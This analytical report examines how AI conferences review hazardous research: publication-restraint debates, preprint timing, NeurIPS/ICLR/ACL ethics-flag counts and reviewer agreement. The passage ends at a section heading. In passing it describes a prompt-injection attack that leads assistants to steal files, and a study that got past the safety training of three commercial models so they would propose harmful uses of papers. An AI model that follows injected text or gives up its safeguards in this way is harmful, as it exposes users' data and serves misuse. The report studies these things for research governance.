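The first paper should be published, provided that the company has made the repair. Before the repair, any reader could use the paper to steal files, but afterward it mainly helps other companies check their own products. An ethics reviewer would therefore want to know when the authors told the company and when it acted. If the attack works on most assistants, because language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from text they are reading, then one company's repair solves little and the case for early publication is weaker.

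The second paper is harder to judge. Software companies could run the model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds, but a small hospital with an old server probably would not. The risk also depends on which parts are released. Defenders can learn about the threat from the test results, which give an attacker little help, while the weights are most useful to people who could never have trained such a model. It would be reasonable to publish the results, describe the method and give the weights only to vetted defenders.

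Even that protects less than it would have in 2020. AI coding agents can now write working programs from a description, so people with modest skills can do more with the text of a paper than Shevlane and Dafoe had reason to assume.

### Conferences as gatekeepers

In *It's Time to Do Something*, Brent Hecht and colleagues propose that reviewers require papers to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative" (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They first made the proposal in 2018, on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery. Researchers already predict the benefits of their work when they apply for funding, so they can hardly object to predicting its harms with the same care. As a first test of which impacts are reasonable to consider, authors would address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

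Hecht and colleagues would still publish a paper that everyone expected to do more harm than good, but they would require its authors to describe technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. A habit of choosing harmful projects would count against a researcher in hiring and promotion, as plagiarism does. Only grant proposals would face real resistance because of their expected harm. If a paper had a working exploit in its appendix, the proposal would lead to a franker discussion of the exploit, but the exploit would still be published.

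Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, wanted limits on publication. He assumes that some people will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible. Ready-made tools keep reducing the skill this takes, and copying software costs almost nothing, so control after release hardly works. He ranks what researchers can share by how easily others can use it, from an idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and trained models to source code and a finished product. Authors can stop at any step. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, released only pseudocode, to protect the poker community and online poker companies.

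Journal editors could likewise reject a paper over security concerns, or demand staged or delayed publication while others examine how people might misuse it.

Hagendorff gives two replies to the objection that someone else will do the work anyway. The first is that restraint spreads by imitation, though the studies he cites include work on solar panels and diets, where people face less competition than in machine learning. The second is that discoveries are not inevitable, so others might not do the work. This second reply is fair for a surprising idea but much less persuasive when several laboratories are close to the same result.

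He is candid about the costs. Careful researchers lose credit to careless ones, and a laboratory can use secrecy as marketing.

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit coalition that works on responsible uses of AI. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that conferences divide ethics review between two groups. Ordinary reviewers would judge how seriously the authors had considered the consequences of their research, much as they judge whether the authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel of experts from several disciplines would decide what to do about papers that posed a significant risk but otherwise deserved acceptance. It would first look for a way to publish, for example by redacting a passage, releasing the work in stages or restricting the code to vetted people.

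The reason for the division is that authors will hide risks if disclosing them can get a paper rejected. NeurIPS has followed this advice only in part. Its technical reviewers can still mark a paper down on ethical grounds, so an author who describes a serious hazard and has no good remedy for it runs some risk of a lower score.

Partnership on AI also lists ways its advice could backfire. A thorough discussion of misuse might show attackers what to do, in which case the conference could require it for review and redact it before publication. Reviewers may also be more dangerous if they mistakenly believe they have caught every risk. Biology offers only limited reassurance about redaction. A US advisory board on biosecurity once recommended redacting parts of a paper but reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the authors and journal would have complied.

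### The case for openness

Critics of gatekeeping can point to long experience with security tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security professionals that open tools help defenders more than they help adversaries, many of whom would get the tools anyway. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made the same argument when his team released a language model in full. He accepted that such models were dangerous and saw this as a reason to let more researchers study them.

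Openness also lets outsiders check a claim. If a team reports that its model can break into most corporate networks but shares neither its code nor its test set, governments have to take the result on trust. *Autonomous Research Agents* compares this to safety testing, where Charnock and colleagues argue that restricting outside evaluators makes them miss more problems.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) expresses the argument mathematically for the release of AI models. Commey assumes that a group without access finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and an open release adds that fraction of the capability for the group. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so after one year a release adds 39% of the capability for those attackers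 and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic criminals, whose rate is close to zero, gain nearly all of it.

The rates are illustrative, and in a fuller version of the model each of four release policies came out best under some settings. Still, the arithmetic explains much of the disagreement. People who worry about hostile states see restriction holding back defenders rather than attackers, while people who worry about ordinary criminals see it working. For attack papers with ready-to-run code, ordinary criminals seem to me the larger concern, since a capable state can usually write the code itself.

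Some authors now use this reasoning to justify their own papers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can influence the answers of AI search engines by planting posts online. In the dual-use section, the researchers defend publication by arguing that companies already sell such services, so the figures are more useful to defenders than to manipulators. They withhold their content templates and other tools. Publishing the figures but not the tools is sensible, but authors have an obvious interest in concluding that the threat already exists, so a reviewer should check the evidence for it.

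A second objection to gatekeeping is that nobody can reliably foresee misuse. Early critics of the GPT-2 decision thought the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later models soon began to remove that limitation. Research on generating images turned out to help people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Hecht and colleagues answer that many harms are predictable, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs, and that authors already claim benefits under the same uncertainty. This answer works well for familiar harms but much less well for a new capability, where a reviewer can miss the real danger or imagine one for any paper.

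Reviewers may also suppress useful safety work. A paper with an alarming title may be the warning that defenders need, and Partnership on AI acknowledges that reviewers could misjudge harmless or beneficial research and reject it unfairly. The incentives probably push reviewers toward caution. People may blame them for letting a harmful paper through, but nobody notices when a defense is never built because a paper wasn't published. Hagendorff himself reports polls in which most researchers opposed letting editors reject papers over doubts about their social acceptability.

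Restriction also leaves powerful tools with a few organizations. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) acknowledges this and describes a compromise in which vetted institutions use sensitive AI systems through monitored cloud services. A conference has no such service. It could ask authors to arrange one, but only large laboratories could easily do so.

### The timing problem

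Preprints weaken any gatekeeper's control over publication, because a conference cannot withhold a paper that is already public. The table shows how long a paper has been public at each stage if its authors post it on the day of the full submission deadline. The dates are for 2026 and come from the NeurIPS calendar and the NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days public |
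|---|---|---|
| Full paper due | May 6 | 0 |
| Main ethics review begins | July 6 | 61 |
| Main ethics review ends | July 20 | 75 |
| Authors see their reviews | July 22 | 77 |
| Emergency ethics review ends | August 13 | 99 |
| Authors learn the decision | September 24 | 141 |
| Main conference opens in Sydney | December 8 | 216 |

By the time an ethics reviewer opens a paper, anyone who wanted to copy its method has had two months to do so. Many authors post their papers even earlier. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that 1,083 ICLR submissions, about a fifth of those it examined, were on the preprint server arXiv before the decision, some of them a year before the submission deadline. The conference accepted 49% of these papers and 33% of the others, perhaps partly because the early papers were better. If so, the papers that are public before ethics review may be the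 ones most worth reading, including for attackers.

Reviewers often know that a paper is public. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two 2021 computer science conferences, including ICML, and more than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. A reviewer who finds that a paper describing a hacking tool is already on arXiv could reasonably wonder what flagging it for ethics review would achieve.

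Hagendorff says preprint servers may impede responsible disclosure. He cites an article on ethics in mathematics whose authors asked mathematicians what they would do with an algorithm that broke common encryption. A typical answer was "I would publish it on arXiv immediately." Some of Hecht's coauthors suggested that journalists stop covering preprints altogether, which would at least reduce the publicity.

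After a preprint appears, review can still affect what else the authors release, most importantly code. If they have held the code back until acceptance, an ethics reviewer can ask them to restrict it or leave out the working exploits, which mainly hinders less skilled attackers, who need it most. The same applies to datasets and model weights. Once people have downloaded any of these, nobody can recall the copies.

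Changing the wording achieves less. Authors can cut a dangerous detail from the final version, but arXiv keeps earlier versions online, and a reader could easily find the cut by comparing the two. Adding advice for defenders is useful at any time.

The conference also keeps full control of its own prestige. Rejection may cost a paper some readers who would have used it for defense, but it may also discourage the next team from starting a similar project, or persuade it to consider the hazard before posting anything. (What authors of flagged papers actually did after rejection is a question for the tracking data.)

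If authors kept hazardous papers offline until the decision, the 141 days could give defenders a head start. Commey states that this kind of early access to a model helps only if selected defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find their own route and before the public release. Confidential review alone would not meet that condition, because reviewers are not allowed to share a submission with the people who could repair the flaw, so the authors would have to tell them.

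### Harmful uses of ordinary papers

In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find harmful uses for ordinary papers with no visible hazard. They took 51 recent ACL papers on language technology and got around the safety training of three models, GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each paper, every model wrote a research proposal that used the paper's data, methods or tools for harm. The researchers judged the proposals technically plausible and found potential for misuse in all five research areas they covered, one of which was ethics, bias and fairness.

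The same models graded the 153 proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. GPT-4.1's scores averaged about 4.4, Grok-3's about 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 3.7. Their scores were closest on harmfulness and differed more on whether the plan would work, which is also harder for human reviewers to judge. GPT-4.1 once missed that a proposal did not name its dataset. Hashemi and colleagues concluded that a credible assessment still needs human judges.

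The study does not establish how dangerous the papers were. The researchers chose papers that looked open to misuse, so the result cannot show how common the problem is in the field. Nobody carried out any of the proposals. In a pilot, the models also wrote a harmful proposal from a question the researchers had made up, which suggests that the models would have posed some of the danger even without the papers.

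Even so, the result is a problem for a system that judges papers one at a time. If a language model can generate a harmful use for a fairness tool, a possible harmful use is a poor reason to flag a paper. Reviewers need to ask how much a particular paper adds. Partnership on AI similarly advises authors to focus on the capability their own work adds, and to cite earlier papers for risks that a whole field shares.

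But small increases add up, even when reviewers correctly find that each of twenty papers on hacking agents adds little. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper by the family of models and methods likely to grow out of it. That is hard for an individual reviewer, who sees only a handful of submissions and has a few weeks to review them.

Program chairs could set release rules once for a whole line of research. For instance, they might decide that researchers who build agents that write exploits should give the code only to vetted researchers, and reviewers would then just check that each submission complied. Similarly, Partnership on AI proposed in 2021 exploring risk levels for AI research, modeled on the biosafety levels of biological laboratories.

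## What the conferences' own counts show

Several conferences have published how many papers reviewers flagged for ethics review, and a few have also published the outcomes. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR have flagged roughly 3% to 6% of submissions in the years with usable figures, and the organizers have very rarely rejected a paper on ethical grounds. No conference has published how many of its flagged papers describe attacks or hazardous abilities.

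### The published figures

NeurIPS has the longest series of counts. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reproduces the 2020 chairs' account of their pilot. Bengio and colleagues covered 2021, and NeurIPS (2023) gave figures for 2022 and 2023. The only count for 2024 is a line in a press fact sheet, in which NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 flagged papers.

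ICLR described its 2023 process in a blog post. The ICLR figures for 2022 and 2026 are unofficial. They come from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), which counted the ticked ethics boxes in the conference's public reviews.

Two language technology conferences have also published counts. The ethics chairs and program chairs of NAACL, the meeting of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, wrote separate accounts of the 2021 conference. The ethics chairs of ACL, the association's main conference, reported in ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

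| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Flag rate | Decisions on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – (13 reviewed) | – | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted (all 8 became final) |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 1,797 | 143 | 8.0% | 7 conditionally accepted (6 became final, 1 rejected) |
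| ICLR 2022 | – | 107 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for 4 |
| ICLR 2023 | – | 190 | – | 5 conditionally accepted |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | – |
| NeurIPS 2024, both tracks | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | – |
| ACL 2024 | – | 391 | – | Rejection recommended for 4 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% | – |

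A dash means the cited accounts give no figure. The rate for ICLR 2026 is the unofficial count of flags divided by the official count of valid submissions, so it is approximate.

The NeurIPS series seems to stop in 2024. The fact sheet for the following year (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of papers they reviewed. Neither the main-track chairs' report on 2025 nor *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) mentions ethics flags. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count for 2026 either.

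ICML does not appear to have published a count of ethics flags for any year, but it does publish figures on other kinds of misconduct. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. ICLR's official reports are similar. Its retrospective on 2026 counts 779 submissions rejected without a decision on their merits, for procedural or content violations, but gives no figure for ethics flags.

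### The load on ethics reviewers

The figures are most useful for planning. At NeurIPS, the number of flagged papers more than tripled between 2021 and 2024, but the number of ethics reviewers did not rise steadily with it. There were 105 ethics reviewers in 2021 (2.5 flagged papers per reviewer), 128 in 2022 (3.7), 396 in 2023 (1.3) and 377 in 2024 (2.5). The actual workload is higher when each paper gets two reviews, as NeurIPS intended in 2021, when ethics reviewers had four or five papers each.

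Bengio and colleagues found that 202 of 264 flagged papers received two ethics reviews, 48 received one and 14 received none. Elsewhere in the same post, they give the total as 265.

In 2024, ACL's ethics chairs said their major issue was anticipating the volume of reviews. They asked for statistics from earlier conferences so that their successors could recruit enough people. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* now sets a target of at least 150 active ethics reviewers. It asks the chairs to screen flagged papers within 48 hours and to compile statistics for a public blog after the conference.

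### Why the years are hard to compare

The 13 NeurIPS papers from 2020 include only those with strong technical reviews, a filter the conference dropped in 2021. The twentyfold increase in the table between those years may therefore not reflect a similar increase in ethical problems. The 2020 chairs did not say how many papers reviewers flagged in total.

NAACL's ethics chairs received 156 flagged papers from three tracks. They removed some of the flags, most of which had no written justification, and sent 113 papers to ethics reviewers. ACL's chairs identified 75 of 391 flagged papers as needing a full review.

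At ICLR in 2023, the program chairs reviewed all 190 flagged papers and decided which ones to send to the ethics committee. They gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. They did not send the committee papers on models with "potential ethical biases", such as large language models, if nobody had deployed the model and there was no immediate harm. Under this rule, a paper on a hacking agent tested only in a laboratory might well never have reached the ethics committee.

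NeurIPS has published two sets of figures for papers flagged in 2022. In their original report, the ethics chairs counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, 500 in all. A year later, their successors gave 362 and 112, or 474 in all, in a table marked as preliminary. NeurIPS did not explain the difference. Perhaps only one count includes some papers that the chairs added late in the process through keyword searches, but that would not explain why the main track's figure fell while the other track's rose.

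The choice of figure affects at least one conclusion. In 2023 the ethics chairs were "heartened" that reviewers had flagged fewer papers in the datasets track, 107, even though submissions to it had more than doubled. The number flagged fell if the earlier figure is 112, but rose if it is 81. The share of submissions flagged fell either way, from 25% or 18% to 11%.

**Changes to the form.** A change to the review form explains the lower overall flag rate in 2023 more simply than the chairs' view that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2022, reviewers could flag a main-track paper without naming an area of concern, and 80 of the 362 flagged papers had none. The 2023 form required at least one area, which probably discouraged some careless flags. Without those 80 papers, the main-track rate for 2022 would have been 2.7%, lower than the 2023 rate of 3.2%. Some reviewers who left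 the area blank would presumably have chosen one if required, so the comparable 2022 rate is somewhere between 2.7% and the reported rate. The overall rate rose to 5.5% in 2024, which is equally weak evidence that researchers had become less ethical.

Much of ICLR's rise from 107 flagged submissions to 1,100 in four years comes from the growth of the conference. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions from 2021 through 2026. That is 5.2%, close to the 2026 rate, even though their 2021 data contain no flags. ICLR (2025) reported 11,603 submissions for 2025, 4,341 more than the year before, and the number rose by another two-thirds in 2026.

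Some of the flags in 2026 may also concern the use of AI to write papers. That year, ICLR treated undisclosed use of language models as a violation of its code of ethics, and it found many submissions that cited nonexistent papers. A reviewer who noticed an invented reference had good reason to flag the submission for ethics review.

### What reviewers flagged at NeurIPS

NeurIPS published a breakdown by area for three years. The table covers the main track only. The percentages are shares of each year's flagged papers, and a paper can appear under several areas.

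| Area | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 (13%) | 47 (13%) | 122 (31%) |
| Privacy and security | 51 (19%) | 63 (17%) | 91 (23%) |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 (8%) | 35 (10%) | 83 (21%) |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 52 (20%) | 47 (13%) | 76 (19%) |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 (18%) | 56 (15%) | 63 (16%) |
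| Responsible research practice | 30 (11%) | 30 (8%) | 61 (15%) |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 (13%) |
| Legal compliance | 28 (11%) | 17 (5%) | 39 (10%) |
| "I don't know" | – | 38 (10%) | – |
| No area given | – | 80 (22%) | – |
| **Flagged papers** | **265** | **362** | **395** |

NeurIPS printed higher percentages for 2023, because it divided that year's counts by 362, the total for 2022. The table divides them by 395.

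The ethics chairs drew attention to discrimination, bias and fairness, which they said reviewers had flagged at nearly triple the rate of the year before. With the correct total, the rate rose from 13% to 31%, which is still a large increase. But reviewers flagged every named area more often that year, and the new form is probably part of the reason. They ticked named areas 295 times for 362 papers in 2022 and 588 times for 395 papers in 2023.

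Bengio and colleagues said that the 2021 form had listed plagiarism by mistake, since ethics reviewers were not supposed to handle it, but research integrity stayed in the counts for the next two years. ICML now sends such flags straight to its program chairs, so a future ICML count might leave them out and be lower for that reason alone.

### Dangerous-capability papers in the totals

As at ICML, the closest areas for a hacking agent or a toxin-design model were "privacy and security" and "inappropriate potential applications and impact". If reviewers flagged all such papers under those two areas, there were at most 103 in 2021 and 167 in 2023, or 1.1% and 1.4% of main-track submissions. Some reviewers may have used the new box for breaches of the code instead, which would raise the 2023 maximum to 220.

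The real numbers for dangerous-capability papers are probably far lower. The 2021 NeurIPS form used consent as its example for "privacy and security" and human rights as its example for "inappropriate applications". The common problems Bengio and colleagues described that year included generators of fake text and faces, surveillance by face or voice recognition, and police profiling. The two areas' share of all ticks also fell from 39% in 2021 to 28% in 2023, so most of the growth in ticks was in other areas.

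The breakdown also ends in 2023, three years before investigators documented ransomware run entirely by a language model. Reviewers may flag many more hacking papers now, but the 2024 total of 958 is not broken down, so it can't show whether they do.

Attack papers come up repeatedly in the organizers' written accounts, though always without a number:

- **NeurIPS 2021.** Bengio and colleagues listed poor handling of security vulnerabilities among the most common types of issue. Their example was an attack on a publicly deployed system whose authors had not adequately told the organization concerned before publication.
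- **ACL 2024.** The ethics chairs named attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes, along with the building of text collections and the use of language models for unsuitable purposes. They advised authors to use coordinated disclosure.
- **ICLR 2025.** In *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a forum post, an attendee using the name "root" described the organizers' presentation on ethics flags. Reviewers' initial concerns included "attack methods without mitigation" and potential for misuse. After the organizers had sorted the cases, the largest group was the legality of data, with 38, while misuse and privacy were also substantial.

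The ICLR account is second-hand, but it suggests that the organizers at one point grouped attack papers separately. If so, they would only need to publish the number of papers in that group. The organizers of these conferences don't mention any flagged paper on biological or chemical weapons in their accounts.

NeurIPS also looked for papers that its reviewers had missed. In 2021 and 2022 the chairs searched submissions for terms related to surveillance, facial recognition and generated biometric data. In 2021 they also searched for datasets that their creators had withdrawn. They chose topics that had caused trouble before. Neither report mentions a search for exploits, malware or pathogens, so the searches would probably have missed a dangerous-capability paper that no reviewer flagged.

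ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so an outsider could produce its missing count by reading the 1,100 submissions flagged in 2026 and recording which ones concern attacks or hazardous abilities. NeurIPS and ICML make rejected papers public only if their authors agree, so the organizers would have to do the count themselves.

### Rejections and conditions

The published accounts include about eight papers that conferences rejected at least partly because of ethics review. NeurIPS rejected four in 2020. In 2021 it rejected one from the main track and one, partly for ethical reasons, from the datasets track. NAACL rejected one of its seven conditionally accepted papers, and ACL rejected one in 2024 on its ethics committee's recommendation.

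The total could be higher. NAACL's ethics chairs recommended rejecting four papers, but they did not report the outcomes and did not know whether any of the papers would have been rejected for other reasons. At NeurIPS in 2022, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four datasets papers and left the decision to the track chairs. If all eight papers were rejected, the total would be about 16. Neither total includes papers that technical reviewers marked down on ethical grounds.

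Organizers have said little about their reasons. The 2020 chairs did not publish the criteria behind their four rejections. Computational Complexity objected that there was a "fine line" between rejecting a paper for unethical methods and rejecting it because reviewers disliked its question or result. The single main-track rejection in 2021 came after the program chairs and ethics chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. With more time, the same paper might have been acceptable.

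All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 were published, as were six of the seven at NAACL. Most of NAACL's conditions asked for clarification about research on human subjects, approval by institutional review boards, or compliance with websites' terms of service, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. Such conditions would change nothing in a paper on a hacking agent. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 sometimes recommended restrictions on distributing data or code, which are more relevant to such a paper, but Bengio and colleagues did not report how many papers received that advice or how many authors followed it.

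Ethics review led to a rejection or a condition for only 3.4% of flagged papers in the NeurIPS main track in 2021, 2.6% at ICLR in 2023 and 4.9% in the NAACL main track. But most flagged papers, like most submissions, are rejected on technical grounds, so nobody has to decide whether to reject them for ethical reasons alone.

Among papers with a good chance of acceptance, the share is far higher. NeurIPS rejected or imposed conditions on 11 of the 13 strong papers it reviewed in 2020. NAACL's ethics chairs made recommendations only on the 30 papers not already heading for rejection, and recommended conditions or rejection for 19 of them. Both samples are small and several years old, but they suggest that the 3% figure understates the risk for a technically excellent hacking paper if someone flags it.

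A serious ethics concern does not necessarily keep a paper out. At ACL in 2024, the ethics committee found major issues in 27 papers (26 in another part of the same report). Seven of these were later submitted to ACL with reviews from the shared reviewing service. ACL accepted three, based on the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations, and the ethics chairs could only repeat their advice. Three of the four papers that the committee wanted to reject never reached ACL's decision stage. Their authors may have abandoned them or submitted them elsewhere.

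### Effects that the counts miss

None of these figures measures harm prevented. Estimating that would require knowing what each paper would have contained without ethics review, who would have used the hazardous part, and whether they could have found it elsewhere, and conferences record none of this. If one paper's authors removed a working exploit and another's added a sentence about misuse, both papers would count as conditional acceptances that became final.

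Advice with no condition attached is even harder to trace. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews that NeurIPS counted in 2021, or 31%. Some said they had benefited and made significant improvements, but Bengio and colleagues did not count the improvements. Authors whose papers are still under review also have a reason to be polite.

The counts don't measure deterrence either. A team that reads the Code of Ethics and decides to withhold its exploit code may never receive a flag. The number of flags would fall if many teams did this, but it would also fall if reviewers stopped paying attention, and a rise would be just as ambiguous.

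A little evidence suggests that ethics review at conferences influences research before papers are submitted. The NeurIPS ethics chairs wrote in 2022 that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own ethics reviews of research projects and had cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. The chairs did not say how many projects these reviews had changed, and they had an interest in showing that their work mattered.

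NAACL's program chairs found ethics review "very difficult to execute well" and argued that most of it should happen before submission, largely through institutional review boards and universities' legal departments. That would suit the problems they had mostly dealt with, such as consent and scraped data, but it would do much less for papers on hacking agents, which typically don't need an ethics board's approval.

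## How far reviewers agree, and what they know

At NeurIPS in 2021, two separate committees reviewed each of 882 papers. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Ethics reviewers agreed with each other much more often when assessing flagged papers, so luck seems to matter most when a technical reviewer decides whether to flag a paper. The published figures give little sign that NeurIPS had ethics reviewers who knew about hacking or pathogens.

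### The same papers, reviewed twice

The double reviews were part of an experiment on how much luck affects whether a paper is accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran it as that year's program chairs, describe the method in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They chose a tenth of the submissions at random, assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random into two committees. Neither committee knew that the other existed. The 882 papers are those still under review when authors first saw their reviews.

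| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.58%. Neither committee flagged 840 of those papers, and both flagged the other three. If the committees had chosen their 23 and 22 flagged papers at random, they would on average have agreed on 95.03% of papers and had about 0.6 flagged papers in common (23 × 22 ÷ 882).

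Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 0 if two judges agree only as often as a lottery would and 1 if they always agree. To calculate it, one divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(95.58 − 95.03) ÷ (100 − 95.03) ≈ 0.11

The committees flagged only three papers in common, which is very few to base a kappa on. With two, kappa would have been 0.07, and with four it would have been 0.16. If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have had three or more in common only about 2% of the time, so they were probably reacting to something real in the papers. The strength of their agreement is much less certain. Each committee flagged about 13% of the papers that the other had flagged, but with samples this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 32%.

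The same committees agreed better about acceptance. They disagreed on 23% of papers, against 35% expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.35. But they agreed no better on which papers to feature than on ethics flags. One set of committees recommended 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other 25, again with only 3 in common. Reviewers seem to find it hard to agree when they must pick out a few papers in a hundred, whatever they are looking for.

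Most flagged papers are also flagged by only one reviewer. Bengio and colleagues reported that only 8 papers in the main track that year were flagged by more than one reviewer. If each paper's three or four reviewers had flagged at random, the number would have been about 3. One flag is enough to start an ethics review, so some reviewers may have seen no need to add a second. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 flagged ICLR papers and found that in most of them, one reviewer out of three to five raised the ethical concern and the others discussed technical matters.

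None of this shows how well reviewers would agree about a paper on a hacking agent. The program chairs did not break down the flags on the duplicated papers by area. If these resembled the rest of that year's flags, at most nine or ten from each set of committees concerned security or harmful applications. Reviewers may agree more easily about an obvious hazard than about the average flagged paper. But many attack papers look routine to people who read a lot of them, and whether such a paper is flagged may depend on whether the committee happens to include one worried reviewer.

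### When two ethics reviewers read the same paper

In the 2021 main track, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews. Bengio and colleagues reported that for 61% of these papers, at least one ethics reviewer ticked a box to say that there was no ethical issue. In 58% of those cases the other reviewer ticked it too, and in 42% the other reviewer saw an issue. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of each outcome:

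| Verdicts of the two ethics reviewers | Calculation | Share of papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both found no issue | 61% × 58% | 35% | 71 |
| They split | 61% × 42% | 26% | 52 |
| Both found an issue | 100% − 61% | 39% | 79 |

The two reviewers agreed on about three-quarters of the papers. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.49. This is far higher than the 0.11 for flags, but the comparison is not quite fair because ethics reviewers see a small, preselected group of papers, often with a note on what worried the person who flagged them. They also join the paper's discussion, so one may have read the other's opinion before finishing their own.

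In a second box, ethics reviewers recorded whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer said they had not, and in 43% of those cases the other reviewer thought the acknowledgement was adequate. So the reviewers disagreed on about 35% of papers, and kappa falls to about 0.23.

This second question is usually the more important one for a dangerous-capability paper. Hardly anyone would deny that criminals could misuse a hacking agent, so reviewers mostly have to judge whether the authors have dealt with that risk well enough. If ethics reviewers agree less about this, the advice the authors receive depends heavily on which reviewer writes it.

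In 35% of papers both reviewers found no issue, but in 82% at least one said that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. In at least 17% of papers, then, a reviewer said the authors had failed to acknowledge an issue that neither reviewer had found. Perhaps some reviewers chose that answer whenever a paper didn't discuss ethics. Whatever the reason, the form probably confused them, and confusion may also explain some of the apparent disagreement between reviewers.

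A conference that assigns only one ethics reviewer per paper will never see such disagreement. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a compilation of advice for the language technology conferences, says each paper needs only one ethics review. If ACL's reviewers split as often as those at NeurIPS, the verdict on about a quarter of papers would depend on which volunteer reviewed them. In its handbook for the 2025 conference, ACL instead asks for two reviewers per paper where possible.

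### Mistaken flags

When both ethics reviewers find no issue with a flagged paper, the flag was presumably a mistake. By that standard, about a third of the flags in 2021 were mistaken. Some reviewers had flagged papers because they did not like them, for example when the results were badly presented. Others had flagged plagiarism, which they should have reported to the program chairs.

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers that year, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers and 20% of papers overall. The flags may have hurt some papers' chances, but the gap could also arise if reviewers often flagged papers they already thought were weak.

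By the original count, 115 of the 419 papers flagged in the NeurIPS main track in 2022 came with no area of concern. NeurIPS reported that its ethics chairs had to check all 115 by hand and that 103 had no apparent ethical issue. So about a quarter of all main-track flags were mistaken, even if every flag that named an area was correct.

Many of those flags were probably wrong too. In the Datasets and Benchmarks track, where every flag named an area, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. But when a flag was right, the problem was usually substantial. The ethics chairs classed the issues in 25 of the other 31 papers as serious and recommended rejection or conditions for four more. The remaining two papers had minor issues.

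Mistaken flags take up ethics reviewers' time and may also make a correct flag easier to ignore. An area chair who has seen several mistaken flags may assume that a lone reviewer's worry about a toxin-design model is mistaken too.

### Papers that nobody flagged

Missed papers are harder to count, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows what the reviewers overlooked. The duplicate reviews provide some evidence, since the first committees passed over 19 papers that the second flagged, and the second passed over 20 that the first flagged. Some of those flags were surely mistaken, so not all of these papers should have been flagged.

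The organizers found other missed papers through keyword searches for surveillance, facial recognition, generated biometric data and withdrawn datasets, but NeurIPS did not report how many they found.

These searches show that reviewers missed papers even on subjects that the field had argued about for years. Nobody appears to have run similar searches for newer hazards, but reviewers probably do no better with them. Suitable keywords are also harder to find for these hazards. Machine learning researchers often write that a method "exploits" some structure in the data, "attack" would bring up hundreds of harmless experiments on image classifiers, and "toxicity" usually refers to insulting language. "Malware" and "pathogen" would work better, but a paper on a general-purpose agent that is also good at hacking might contain neither word.

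Bengio and colleagues did the 2021 search late in the review process, which left little time for ethics reviews. They recommended that future organizers flag papers automatically and early, so the process would not depend entirely on technical reviewers.

### Who could judge a cyber or biological hazard

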